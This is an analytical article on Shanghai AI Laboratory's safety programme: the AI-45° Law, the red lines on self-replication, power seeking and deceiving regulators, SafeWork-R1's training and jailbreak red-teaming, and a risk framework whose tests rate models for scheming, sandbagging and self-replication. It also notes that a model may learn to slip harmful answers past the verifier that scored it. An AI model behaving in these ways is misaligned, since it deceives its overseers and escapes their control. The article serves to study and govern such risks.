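# Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork safety research and its public funding

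## The laboratory and the AI-45° Law, 2020 to 2024

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Laboratory) is government-funded. It builds large AI models and studies how to make them safe. Since 2024 it has based its safety work on what its director, Zhou Bowen, calls the AI-45° Law. This principle is that AI safety should advance at the same rate as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The laboratory has since applied the idea to SafeWork-R1, its safety-trained model of July 2025, and to a framework for managing severe risks from the most capable AI models.

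Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory in July 2020, on the last day of the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) (He, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, 2020). In its recruitment material, Shanghai AI Lab calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute". "New-type" is a Chinese policy category for research bodies that have state backing but more freedom in hiring and management than a traditional public institute. According to MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory, state-backed laboratories matter more in China, where they are among the front-runners in AI development, than in the United States, where technology companies drive it. The laboratory is separate from the similarly named Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up in 2019, according to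 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) profile *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, led the laboratory until his death in December 2023. Zhou, who had spent about 14 years at IBM and then run AI research at the online retailer JD.com, took over in 2024. His staff page, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as director from 1 April, but MERICS dates his tenure from July. He still held the post in August 2026, according to his research group's page, TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*.

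The people who proposed a rule for balancing capability against safety work at a laboratory that has a large stake in capability and whose main business is not safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the laboratory's primary aims as supporting China's AI industry and producing technical breakthroughs. In January 2024 the laboratory released InternLM2, a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), jointly with SenseTime and two universities, as Liu reported in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (2024). Two years later it published the far bigger Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources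 trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) repeats the laboratory's description of it as the largest open-source science model in the world.

Before 2025 the laboratory's safety research consisted largely of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes three that the laboratory's researchers published between late 2023 and mid-2024. MM-SafetyBench showed that models which handle both text and images refuse fewer dangerous requests when a related picture accompanies the question. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is more likely to succeed alongside a photograph of a bomb. FLAMES tests in Chinese whether a model's answers fit five groups of values, including fairness, legality and a "morality" group that covers traditional Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. SALAD-Bench covers a wider range of harms, from toxic language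 to help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and also measures how well attack and defence methods work.

### Zhou's speech of July 2024

Zhou presented the AI-45° Law on 4 July 2024 at WAIC's plenary session. The fullest account of his argument from that day is a Shanghai newspaper article by Gao (郜), Ye (叶) and colleagues (2024), *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'clever' and trustworthy"). Zhou began with public fears of private data leaks, forgery and disinformation, bias, job losses and, at the extreme, machines escaping human control. He said that most of these were still potential risks, but that their common cause was unbalanced AI development.

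He illustrated the point with a graph that had capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He described capability as growing exponentially. He called safety techniques such as red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures), guardrails and evaluations scattered and fragmented, and said they came too late, after developers had already built the system. He said this made AI development "lame", and he blamed a gap in investment. In his account, safety research was less systematic than capability research and had less concentrated talent, weaker commercial drive and less computing power. Gao and colleagues report no figures for any of these.

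As a remedy, Zhou proposed that safety and performance develop roughly along a 45-degree line over the long term. He accepted short-term fluctuations but argued that development should not stay below the line for long. Nor should it stay above the line for long, because that much emphasis on safety would hold back progress and industrial use. This upper limit gets less attention than the call for more safety, but it is the most contestable part of the proposal.

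The next day Zhou took part in a forum on frontier AI safety held at the same conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. In his closing remarks he again asked for more investment in safety and went through the three stages of the Causal Ladder, a technical plan he had introduced under that name in the plenary speech. The same month the laboratory and the city government announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* speculates that this body was a candidate to become China's official AI safety institute.

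### The line, the red lines and the yellow line

Five months later, Zhou and three colleagues from the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper repeats the diagnosis in harsher English, calling present systems "crippled AI" because their capability is far ahead of their safety. It keeps Zhou's two axes and his 45-degree line, and offers the law as a guide to reaching trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can.

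The paper adds two kinds of threshold to the graph. A red line marks a risk that no system may reach. Yang and colleagues take their five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western experts, whose participants agreed on them in Beijing in March 2024. An AI system crosses a red line if it

- copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
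- acts to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carries out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently misleads its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

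The laboratory's benchmarks mostly measured what a user could get out of a model. Self-replication, power seeking and deception, which are on this list, concern what a system might do by itself, and questions with right and wrong answers are a poor way to test for that. Deception also affects the other four lines, because they are useful only if someone can tell how close a system has come to them, and a deceptive system would make that measurement unreliable.

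A yellow line is the early warning before a red line. Yang and colleagues mean it to complement AI companies' scaling policies, such as Anthropic's, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain capability levels. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while one above it needs much more rigorous assurance before anyone relies on it. The paper does not specify exactly where the yellow line should lie for each of the five risks. The laboratory first tried to set such thresholds in its 2025 risk framework.

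### The Causal Ladder

The law sets a direction for safety research but names no methods. Yang and colleagues take these from the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI in Zhou's speech, which sorts safety methods into three layers. The ladder is modeled on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his research on probability and cause.

Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. Association is about how likely one thing is when we observe another, written P(*y* | *x*), such as how likely a storm is when the barometer reads low. Intervention is about what happens if we make a change, written P(*y* | do(*x*)), such as how likely a storm is if someone pushes the needle down by hand. The two answers differ because a low reading predicts storms but does not cause them. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took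 a drug and died would have lived without it. Pearl writes such a quantity as P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ occurred.

The approximate alignment layer corresponds to association. It contains the methods that most developers already use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model learns which outputs go with which inputs, but it doesn't necessarily learn why an answer is harmful, so a change to the input that is unrelated to the harm can make the training ineffective. In MM-SafetyBench, for example, adding the photograph to the bomb-making request weakens refusals even though the request is just as dangerous without it.

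The intervenable layer, which corresponds to intervention, covers methods that let people change how a system works internally. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers identify a pattern of activity inside the model that they suspect produces a behaviour, suppress or strengthen that pattern, and check whether the behaviour changes. Zhou's plan also listed "adversarial rehearsal" here. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could not find this term elsewhere in AI research and traced it to Chinese writing about military exercises, which may point to an interest in live, realistic drills.

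In the reflectable layer, which corresponds to counterfactuals, the system examines its own conduct. Zhou described an AI that does its task efficiently while reviewing the effects and possible risks of its actions, and he named counterfactual reasoning as one method. For instance, an AI agent about to delete files would work out what would happen if it did and if it did not, and hold back if the loss could not be undone. It is much less clear how to train a system to do this reliably. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which covers Zhou's talk but not the later paper, says it is unclear which technical methods he had in mind for this layer. Zhou said that current work was mostly in the first layer, with some attempts at the second.

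The ladder is useful for sorting research, but the comparison with Pearl's ladder gives it more authority than is justified. Pearl's rungs are ordered for a mathematical reason. Observational data alone generally cannot answer questions about interventions, and experimental data generally cannot answer counterfactual ones. Nobody has shown anything similar for safety methods. A developer could try to train a model to reflect on its actions using only human feedback, a first-layer method, without first understanding the model's internal mechanism. The layers also differ in who does the reasoning. People reason about the causes of a model's behaviour in the intervenable layer, but in the reflectable layer they have to trust the model's own reasoning.

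### Inherent safeguards, trust and governance

The paper also distinguishes between endogenous and exogenous safeguards, which bears on the same question of trust. An endogenous, or inherent, safeguard is part of the system, such as a disposition that a model acquires in training. An exogenous, or external, safeguard works from outside the system, such as a filter on the model's output, a human supervisor or an independent test. The laboratory favours the inherent kind. It sums up its goal as a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI" on its safety group's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

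This preference makes sense because a filter can fail, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. Since the laboratory publishes many of its models openly, it has more reason than most to want safety built into the model. But an inherent safeguard is harder to check. An inspector can read a filter's rules but must infer a model's disposition from its behaviour, and the red line on deception exists because behaviour can mislead. The two kinds of safeguard therefore work best together, and the paper includes both.

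Yang and colleagues then define five levels of trustworthy AGI: trustworthiness in perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In a hospital, for example, trusting a system's perception means relying on it to read a scan correctly, and trusting its reasoning means relying on the steps from scan to diagnosis. Trusting its decision-making means letting it choose between treatments. Trusting its autonomy means letting it manage a patient overnight with nobody watching, and trusting its collaboration means letting it divide the work with nurses and other AI systems. Each level gives the system more responsibility than the one before, so an error can have more consequences before a person catches it. The levels describe what is being trusted and do not convert into positions on the safety axis.

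On governance, Zhou's speech had already called for safety work throughout development, participation by many parties, and "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators can revise quickly as the technology changes. The paper likewise calls for oversight across the whole life of a system, from design to use, shared among governments, companies, researchers and the public. Few people in the field would object to these proposals, and they are general enough that a government could adopt all of them without deciding who may stop a release, or on what evidence.

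### Can anyone measure 45 degrees?

An angle on a graph depends on the scales of its axes, and the AI-45° Law gives neither axis a unit. The choice of scale can therefore reverse the verdict on whether safety is keeping pace with capability. Suppose that over one year a model's score on a set of difficult tasks rises from 40% to 70%, while the share of attacks it withstands rises from 90% to 97.5%. Capability improved more in percentage points, by 30 against 7.5. But safety improved more if the measure is how many times the failure rate halved, since task failures halved once (from 60% to 30%) and successful attacks halved twice (from 10% to 2.5%).

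| Scale | Gain in capability | Gain in safety | Angle of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 7.5 | 14° |
| Halvings of the failure rate | 1 | 2 | 63° |

The two counts give opposite results for the same model in the same year. On the first, safety has fallen far behind, and the developer should slow down or spend more on it. The second puts safety ahead, and under the law the developer should ease off on safety if this goes on for long. Both scales are reasonable, and the law provides no basis for choosing between them.

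The phrase "the same rate" is also ambiguous. Zhou complains that AI is already below the line. If safety and capability advance equally from now on, the path runs parallel to the line and never reaches it. Similarly, if a developer spends 100 million yuan a year on capability and 1 million on safety, and both budgets double, they have grown at the same rate, but safety still receives one yuan for every hundred spent on capability. To repair the imbalance Zhou describes, safety has to grow faster than capability until the gap closes, which may take many years.

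The law allows some departure from the line, but Yang and colleagues say only that it must stay "within a defined range", without defining the range or saying how long a "short-term" fluctuation can last. A developer at almost any point on the graph can therefore claim to comply.

The upper limit raises a different problem, because it treats safety that runs ahead of capability as an imbalance. Shanghai AI Lab repeats the limit from Zhou's speech on the GitHub page of its AI45 safety platform, which says the balance should not exceed 45 degrees either, "to avoid constraining development". A year after the speech, the state news service restated it in Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that Zhou's graph resembles one from METR, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.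 In METR's version, however, safeguards stay sufficiently ahead of capability. Such a margin is normal where failure cannot be undone. Engineers, for example, build a bridge to carry far more than the heaviest expected load.

The upper limit still has some merit. A model that refuses harmless medical questions in the name of safety does harm, and research on protections against abilities that no system yet has may be wasted. The laboratory also holds that AI is currently well below the line, so the limit does not yet constrain anyone, and both the laboratory and METR would advise more work on safety. Their advice would differ only once safety had caught up with capability.

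The best reply to all these objections is that the law is a guide to priorities, not a measurement. Yang and colleagues call it a guiding principle. Like a doctor's advice to eat a balanced diet, it can be followed without units of balance. On this reading, the head of a laboratory should treat safety as a research goal equal to performance, give it its own talent and computing power, and begin work on it at the design stage. That is a substantial commitment from the director of a leading state-backed developer, and MERICS also read the speech as a call to move investment towards safety.

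This reply seems right, but a guide to priorities cannot certify that a given model is safe enough to release, or show that anyone has followed it. Xinhua Silk Road presents the laboratory's safety evaluations of nearly a hundred models as the law moving from concept into practice. These evaluations may be useful, but the article does not give any model's position on the graph, and a laboratory that had never heard of the law could have run the same tests. The red and yellow lines are more promising in this respect because they do not depend on a slope. A system could be exactly on the 45-degree line and still be able to help someone build a biological weapon, and testing for that ability does not require a common scale for safety and capability.

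## SafeWork-R1, the model released in July 2025

In July 2025 the laboratory put the AI-45° Law into practice with SafeWork-R1, a model that takes text and images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The laboratory built it by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a four-stage procedure called SafeLadder. The main claim of the technical report, Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), is that safety and capability can "coevolve", so that a developer can improve both together.

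Three of the four stages use reinforcement learning based on automatic scores for the model's answers instead of people's preferences. A simple rule can score the answer to a maths problem but not the safety of a reply about a risky chemical, so the laboratory first trained three other models, called verifiers, to score answers for safety, values and knowledge.

### The three verifiers

The safety verifier has to catch dangerous requests that combine a harmless sentence with a harmless picture, which text filters miss. To get examples, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions across 10 categories and 400 subcategories of risk, and paired them with images. Two other models answered, and human annotators sorted the answers into six classes: refusals, answers with a warning, answers that carry no risk, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and nonsense. The class for unnecessary refusals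 matters because a verifier that rewarded every refusal would produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

This process produced 45,000 samples. The laboratory added 20,000 ordinary questions, again to discourage needless refusals, along with existing safety datasets and Chinese material. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller relative of the main base model, on all of this. On the laboratory's own test set, the verifier judged 85.7% of answers correctly, against 77.9% for the runner-up, GPT-4.1. On SIUO, a public test of harmless-looking combinations of text and image, the verifier scored 88.6%, below the 98.2% of the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

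The value verifier scores how well an answer fits human values in situations such as patient privacy, insider trading and press freedom. Language models and human experts filtered its initial set of about 140,000 samples down to just over 80,000. Each question came with one bad answer and two good ones, one short and one long. The verifier averaged 88.2% accuracy on value tests, against 77.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its accuracy was almost the same (88.1%) when it reasoned before giving a score.

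The knowledge verifier is meant to discourage lucky guesses, since a model rewarded only for its final answers can score well despite bad reasoning. The laboratory collected about 120,000 questions from 10 disciplines and kept those that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered inconsistently. Three other models answered these questions, and researchers labelled each response as right or wrong and as certain or uncertain, judging certainty by how often a model repeated the same answer. Only responses that were both right and certain counted as good examples. The larger of the verifier's two versions, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 68.1% on three public tests of models that score answers, compared with 52.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on.

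### The four stages of SafeLadder

SafeLadder begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. These are long chains of reasoning, many from more capable "teacher" models. Researchers kept maths and code solutions only if a check confirmed the answer, removed repetitive reasoning, and balanced the kinds of thinking in the set, such as planning, causal inference and hypothesis testing. This stage mainly teaches the model to work through problems, and little of it is specific to safety.

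Next comes M³-RL, short for multimodal, multitask and multiobjective reinforcement learning. It trains general ability first, and then safety, values and general ability together. The laboratory chose this order because it had found that safety tends to fade when a model goes on to train on complex tasks. The safety material includes disguised versions of dangerous requests, so that the model learns to recognise a request by its substance and not by its wording. Each answer receives a total reward with four parts:

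*R* = *w*₁*R*(visual focus) + *w*₂*R*(helpful) + *w*₃*R*(format) + *w*₄*R*(task)

The visual part rewards attention to the relevant parts of an image. The helpful part rewards useful answers to harmless questions and careful answers to risky ones, and the format part rewards giving the reasoning before the answer. The task part penalises harmful output and rewards answers that are factual and fit human values. Shanghai AI Lab gave the four parts similar weights so that none would dominate, which keeps training stable. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a high score for helpfulness can in principle make up for a penalty for harm, whereas the red lines in the laboratory's 2024 paper are limits that no benefit can offset.

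An algorithm called CPGD (Clipped Policy Gradient Optimization with Policy Drift) turns these rewards into changes to the model. It first computes an answer's advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the good answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the bad ones −0.5. Let *r* be the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training then maximises the average of

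min{ *A* · ln *r*, *A* · clip(ln *r*) } − *α* · KL(old ‖ new)

where "clip" holds ln *r* between ln(1 − *ε*) and ln(1 + *ε*). With *ε* at 0.2, for example, the first term gives no extra credit for making a good answer more than 20% likelier in one update. The last term penalises the new model for drifting away from the old one across all its answers. Both limits guard against a common failure of reinforcement learning, in which a few lucky high scores push a model so far that its other abilities collapse.

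The third stage, Safe-and-Efficient RL, shortens the model's reasoning. The laboratory did this for safety as well as speed, because a reasoning model often goes over dangerous details in its thinking before giving a safe final answer. For each general question, a method called CALE sorts the model's attempts by length and splits them into two halves. Every short attempt gains ½*α* times the average reward of the long half, and every long attempt loses ½*α* times its own reward. With *α* at 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the adjustment is at most 0.025. Even a wrong short answer gets the bonus, but the bonus is too small to outweigh the penalty for being wrong. The laboratory did not apply CALE to the safety and value questions, but it reports that models with this training scored higher on safety and values than models without it.

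SafeLadder ends with Deliberative Search RL, which trains the model to look things up and to state how confident it is. At each step the model thinks, searches or reads a source, and then updates its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and requires reliability, a measure of how well confidence matches correctness, to stay at or above 0.9. A weight *λ* on reliability enforces this. After each update the algorithm multiplies *λ* by exp(*β*(0.9 − *U*)), where *U* is the current reliability, so the weight grows when reliability is below 0.9 and shrinks when it is above.

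On four search tests in the technical report, SafeWork-R1 gave wrong but confident answers 8% of the time, down from 43% for its base model, while accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but it was confidently wrong 46% of the time. However, SafeWork-R1 was underconfident more often than its base model. Its confidence and correctness disagreed on 25% of questions, so it was right but unsure on about 17%, compared with about 1% for the base model. This is usually a good tradeoff for a user who would otherwise act on a false answer.

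### Checks while the model answers

The laboratory also built two ways to steer the model during use. In the automatic method, the model generates four possible continuations of its answer at each step. Separate value models score each continuation for safety, values and knowledge, and a small "gating" model weights the scores according to the question. The system keeps the continuation with the highest weighted total. In the technical report's example of a sensitive request, safety has a weight of 0.8.

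On 1,000 internal test prompts, this external check raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8, but it helped much less with values (96.2 to 97.5) and factual accuracy (49.2% to 54.3%). Shanghai AI Lab attributes the difference to the fact that safe replies to dangerous requests tend to converge on a few kinds of refusal, which are easy to score, while good factual answers vary widely. Although the laboratory prefers inherent safeguards, the external check still improved safety substantially after all of the model's training.

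The manual method lets a user edit the model's written reasoning and then have it answer again. On school science questions that the model had got wrong, one round of editing corrected 97.1%, compared with 94.3% for telling the model about its mistake in conversation. When the same question came up again, the model answered correctly over 90% of the time with the corrected reasoning, compared with about 60% with the full conversation as input.

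### The evidence for safety "aha" moments

According to the technical report, SafeWork-R1 sometimes has safety "aha" moments, or spontaneous insights into a risk. In one example, a user shows the model a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance and control. The model gives tips and then warns that urban snowboarding is risky and may be illegal in some places.

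To look for a mechanism, researchers measured how much knowing the model's internal activity at each point in its output reduced uncertainty about a safe reference answer. This quantity, called mutual information, rose sharply at certain words, including "remember", "avoid" and "legal". Training for shorter reasoning made such words more frequent at these peaks. The published word counts come from the small 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

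This is weak evidence of insight. Safe reference answers are full of words like "legal" and "avoid", so a model about to write those words would resemble the references whether or not it had detected a danger. On the laboratory's own Causal Ladder, the finding is an association. An intervention, such as suppressing the activity at the peaks to see whether the answers became less safe, would be more convincing.

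### Test results

According to Shanghai AI Lab, SafeWork-R1 beat its base model by at least 21 percentage points on each of the four headline safety tests: MM-SafetyBench, MSSBench, SIUO and FLAMES. MSSBench tests whether a model detects when a picture makes an ordinary request unsafe. The laboratory also used XSTest-Safe, which counts how many harmless requests a model accepts, and M³oralBench, which tests moral judgement about images. The table below gives the mean of M³oralBench's three parts, and its last column gives the best score among GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

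| Test | Base model (%) | SafeWork-R1 (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 92.0 | 21.6 | 31% | 82.1 |
| MSSBench (chat only) | 53.8 | 74.8 | 21.0 | 39% | 70.5 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 | 52.3 | 137% | 92.9 |
| FLAMES | 39.1 | 65.3 | 26.2 | 67% | 38.1 |
| XSTest-Safe | 91.2 | 99.2 | 8.0 | 9% | 100.0 |
| M³oralBench | 60.7 | 64.5 | 3.8 | 6% | 74.3 |
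| Mean of the six | 58.9 | 81.1 | 22.2 | 48% | |

The laboratory's headline figure is an average safety improvement of 46.54%. This must be a relative gain, because only SIUO rose by more than 46 percentage points. The mean relative gain across the six tests, calculated from the published scores, is close to that figure, at about 48%. The average improvement in percentage points is 22. Relative gains give most weight to tests on which the base model did badly, and SIUO alone accounts for nearly half of the combined relative gain.

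The 13.45% average gain on seven general tests is also relative. On the five tests in the main results table, the average rose by 7.7 points, from 61.2% to 68.9%. The largest gain was on Olympiad, a set of competition problems in maths and physics, from 40.4% to 59.9%. The sixth test, IFEval, measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The score on it fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, so the failure rate nearly doubled. Shanghai AI Lab describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept when the lab presents a 5.1-point rise on another test as an improvement. The score on the part of M³oralBench that tests how the model responds to moral situations also fell, from 75.7% to 70.9%.

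Researchers then red-teamed the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training. Against single prompts, 95.4% of its responses were harmless, compared with 79.4% for the base model and 95.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over longer conversations, it scored 90.2%, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude. Some of the single-prompt averages, including the base model's, are higher than both category scores listed with them, so these averages either contain errors or include attacks from outside the two categories.

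A bigger problem is that the laboratory judged these tests with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. A model trained this way may learn to give harmful answers that the verifier misses. There is some sign of this in a sample of the conversations that researchers read, where SafeWork-R1's answers sometimes contained harmful content that the verifier did not score as very harmful. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges this limit of its method. The red-team scores are therefore probably too high, though by how much is unknown.

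For the human evaluation, the laboratory recruited 243 people and kept 237 valid responses. Each person held conversations of at least five turns with SafeWork-R1, its base model and three commercial models, in random order, and filled in a questionnaire. Participants rated SafeWork-R1 about level with the leading models and better at identifying risks. The laboratory also ran the conversations through text-analysis software and concluded that its model "never" deceives users, while the others sometimes do. Such software classifies wording and communication style, so it cannot establish that a model never deceives. This limitation matters because consistent deception of designers or regulators is one of the five red lines.

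### Do safety and capability coevolve?

The laboratory repeated the training on three other base models, which makes it less likely that the gains depend on a quirk of one base model. On SIUO, the score of the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 30.8% to 84.2%, and that of the version built on InternVL3-78B, another model for text and images, rose from 44.2% to 86.3%. Scores on general tests mostly rose or held steady. The third version was built on a text-only reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a test of dangerous requests, fell from 62.0% to 0.2%.

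These results show that a developer can make a model much safer and still end up with higher scores on most general tests than it had at the start. Wang (2025), one of the project's core leads, similarly argues in the summary *SafeWork-R1* that safety and general competence need not be zero-sum, given a strong base model and well-designed training. The term "coevolution" suggests a stronger claim, that each improvement helps the other.

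The experiment can't show that, because SafeLadder includes much ordinary capability training. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was not a reasoning model, and teaching such a model to reason at length tends to raise its scores on difficult problems even without safety data. The experiment lacks a comparison model that goes through the same stages without the safety material. If that model did even better on general tests, then the safety material lowered general performance and the capability training made up for the loss.

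The DeepSeek version comes closest to such a comparison, since its base model had already learned to reason and skipped the supervised stage. It improved on competition maths (67.1% to 74.2%) and coding (41.9% to 50.5%), but slipped on graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 58.1%) and a broader maths test (93.2% to 91.8%). Studies that add mostly safety training also tend to find a small loss of ability. Wang, Tu and colleagues, in *STAR-1*, trained reasoning models on only 1,000 safety examples and found an average safety gain of 40% and a 1.1% loss in reasoning. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports large safety gains with a marginal loss of general ability. The laboratory itself observed that safety fades during training on complex tasks, which also suggests some conflict between safety and ability. Most likely, the two goals conflict mildly and a developer who trains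 for both can more than make up for the loss. That result is still valuable because it removes an excuse for neglecting safety.

By the laboratory's own averages, SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in capability, so its path on the graph is at about 73 degrees, which is not close to 45 either. The AI-45° Law allows this for a system that starts below the line, but it means that SafeWork-R1 is an example of safety catching up with capability rather than advancing at the same rate.

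The choice of tests also favours the model. MM-SafetyBench and FLAMES came from the laboratory's own researchers, and Chao Yang and Yan Teng, who led parts of the SafeWork-R1 project, each helped write one. The technical report says that the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data were chosen with a view to "ensuring consistency between the generated data and evaluation benchmarks". This doesn't mean that the model saw the test questions, but it may do worse on risks outside those categories. The gains on MSSBench and SIUO, which came from elsewhere, are better evidence, although they share the same general kinds of risk. The rival models GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 date from April and May 2025, so the laboratory's claim to state-of-the-art safety applied to mid-2025 at most.

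### Open weights and computing power

Outsiders could settle many of these questions, because the laboratory has published the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. The model card, *SafeWork-R1*, lists all four versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free use and modification, including for commercial purposes. The files on Hugging Face date from around November 2025, whereas the technical report came out in July. The safety verifier is also available, at AI45Research's *SafeWork-RM-Safety-7B*, so other researchers can check it as well as the model.

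Few people seem to be using the model. A copy of its page from August 2026, AI45Research's *SafeWork-R1*, shows 12 downloads in the previous month, two compressed versions and no company offering to host it. No independent safety evaluation of the model appears to be public, so nearly everything known about its performance comes from its developer.

The technical report discloses little about computing power. It describes SafeWork-T1, a training system that runs the model, generates its practice answers and runs the verifiers on the same processors to avoid delays from passing data between machines. The laboratory tested the system's speed on 512 Nvidia A800 processors with the 7-billion-parameter model. One training step took 1,486 seconds, compared with 1,820 for verl and 2,433 for OpenRLHF, two widely used open-source systems. Shanghai AI Lab claims "over 30% higher throughput", but these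 times give a gain of 22% over verl and 64% over OpenRLHF.

At that speed, each step uses about 211 processor-hours. The laboratory does not say how many steps it ran, and it used SafeWork-T1 to train only the smallest of the four models. It gives no total for SafeWork-R1 itself, so readers cannot calculate the model's training cost from the technical report.

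## The frontier risk framework and later work, July 2025 to 2026

Zhou announced four projects under the SafeWork name at WAIC in July 2025, including SafeWork-R1 and SafeWork-F1. SafeWork-F1 is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI to turn its red and yellow lines into a procedure. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, it is China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models. It is a guideline, so developers of such models do not have to follow it.

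### From identifying a risk to governing it

The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts severe risks into four domains by the source of harm. Misuse starts with people who want to cause harm. Loss of control starts with a model's tendency to undermine human control, though people can also lose it gradually by supervising less. Accidents come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than economic and social institutions can adapt.

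For each risk, a developer works through six steps: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Persuasion and manipulation is a useful example because most models reached the yellow zone for it in the laboratory's first tests.

The developer first identifies the danger, in this case that someone uses a model to change people's opinions by hidden or unfair means. This counts as misuse because the harm starts with a malicious user.

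Setting the thresholds requires the framework's E-T-C analysis, which covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In this case, the environment might be a free chat service with millions of users, the threat source might be a group trying to swing an election, and the capability might be the ability to change people's minds in conversation. The same model would be far less dangerous on a company's internal help desk. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, such as manipulation on a scale that threatens public safety, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it.

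For the analysis, researchers let the model hold conversations and measure how far the other side's opinion moves. The evaluation then places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, short of the yellow line, the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model and how.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

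A persuasive model in the yellow zone therefore goes on to mitigation. The main mitigation tools in the framework's second version are identity checks on users, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy it, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer applies these tools and evaluates the model again, repeating the process until the risk is acceptable. Governance covers who is responsible for all this, including risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability inside the company.

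### The first tests

The laboratory published its first results in the same month as the framework. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, all available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen had open weights, and five were available only through their developers' services. The researchers included older and newer versions of the same models, and both standard and reasoning models, to see whether newer versions or better reasoning brought more risk. They also scored every model on general abilities such as coding and maths, which provides a rough measure for the capability axis of Zhou's graph.

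The tests covered seven risk areas from three of the four domains, leaving out accidents. Five areas roughly match red lines in the 2024 paper, and the other two, persuasion and collusion, are new. Power seeking had its own red line in 2024 but has no separate test here. The table gives the ratings and shows which areas the laboratory covered again in version 1.5 of the study, in February 2026.

| Risk area | What the experiments measured | Rating in July 2025 | In version 1.5? |
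|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Success in hacking contests and autonomous attacks | All models green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change in opinion after a dialogue | Most models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
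| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secret pursuit of a different objective | All models green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents together | Not rated | No |

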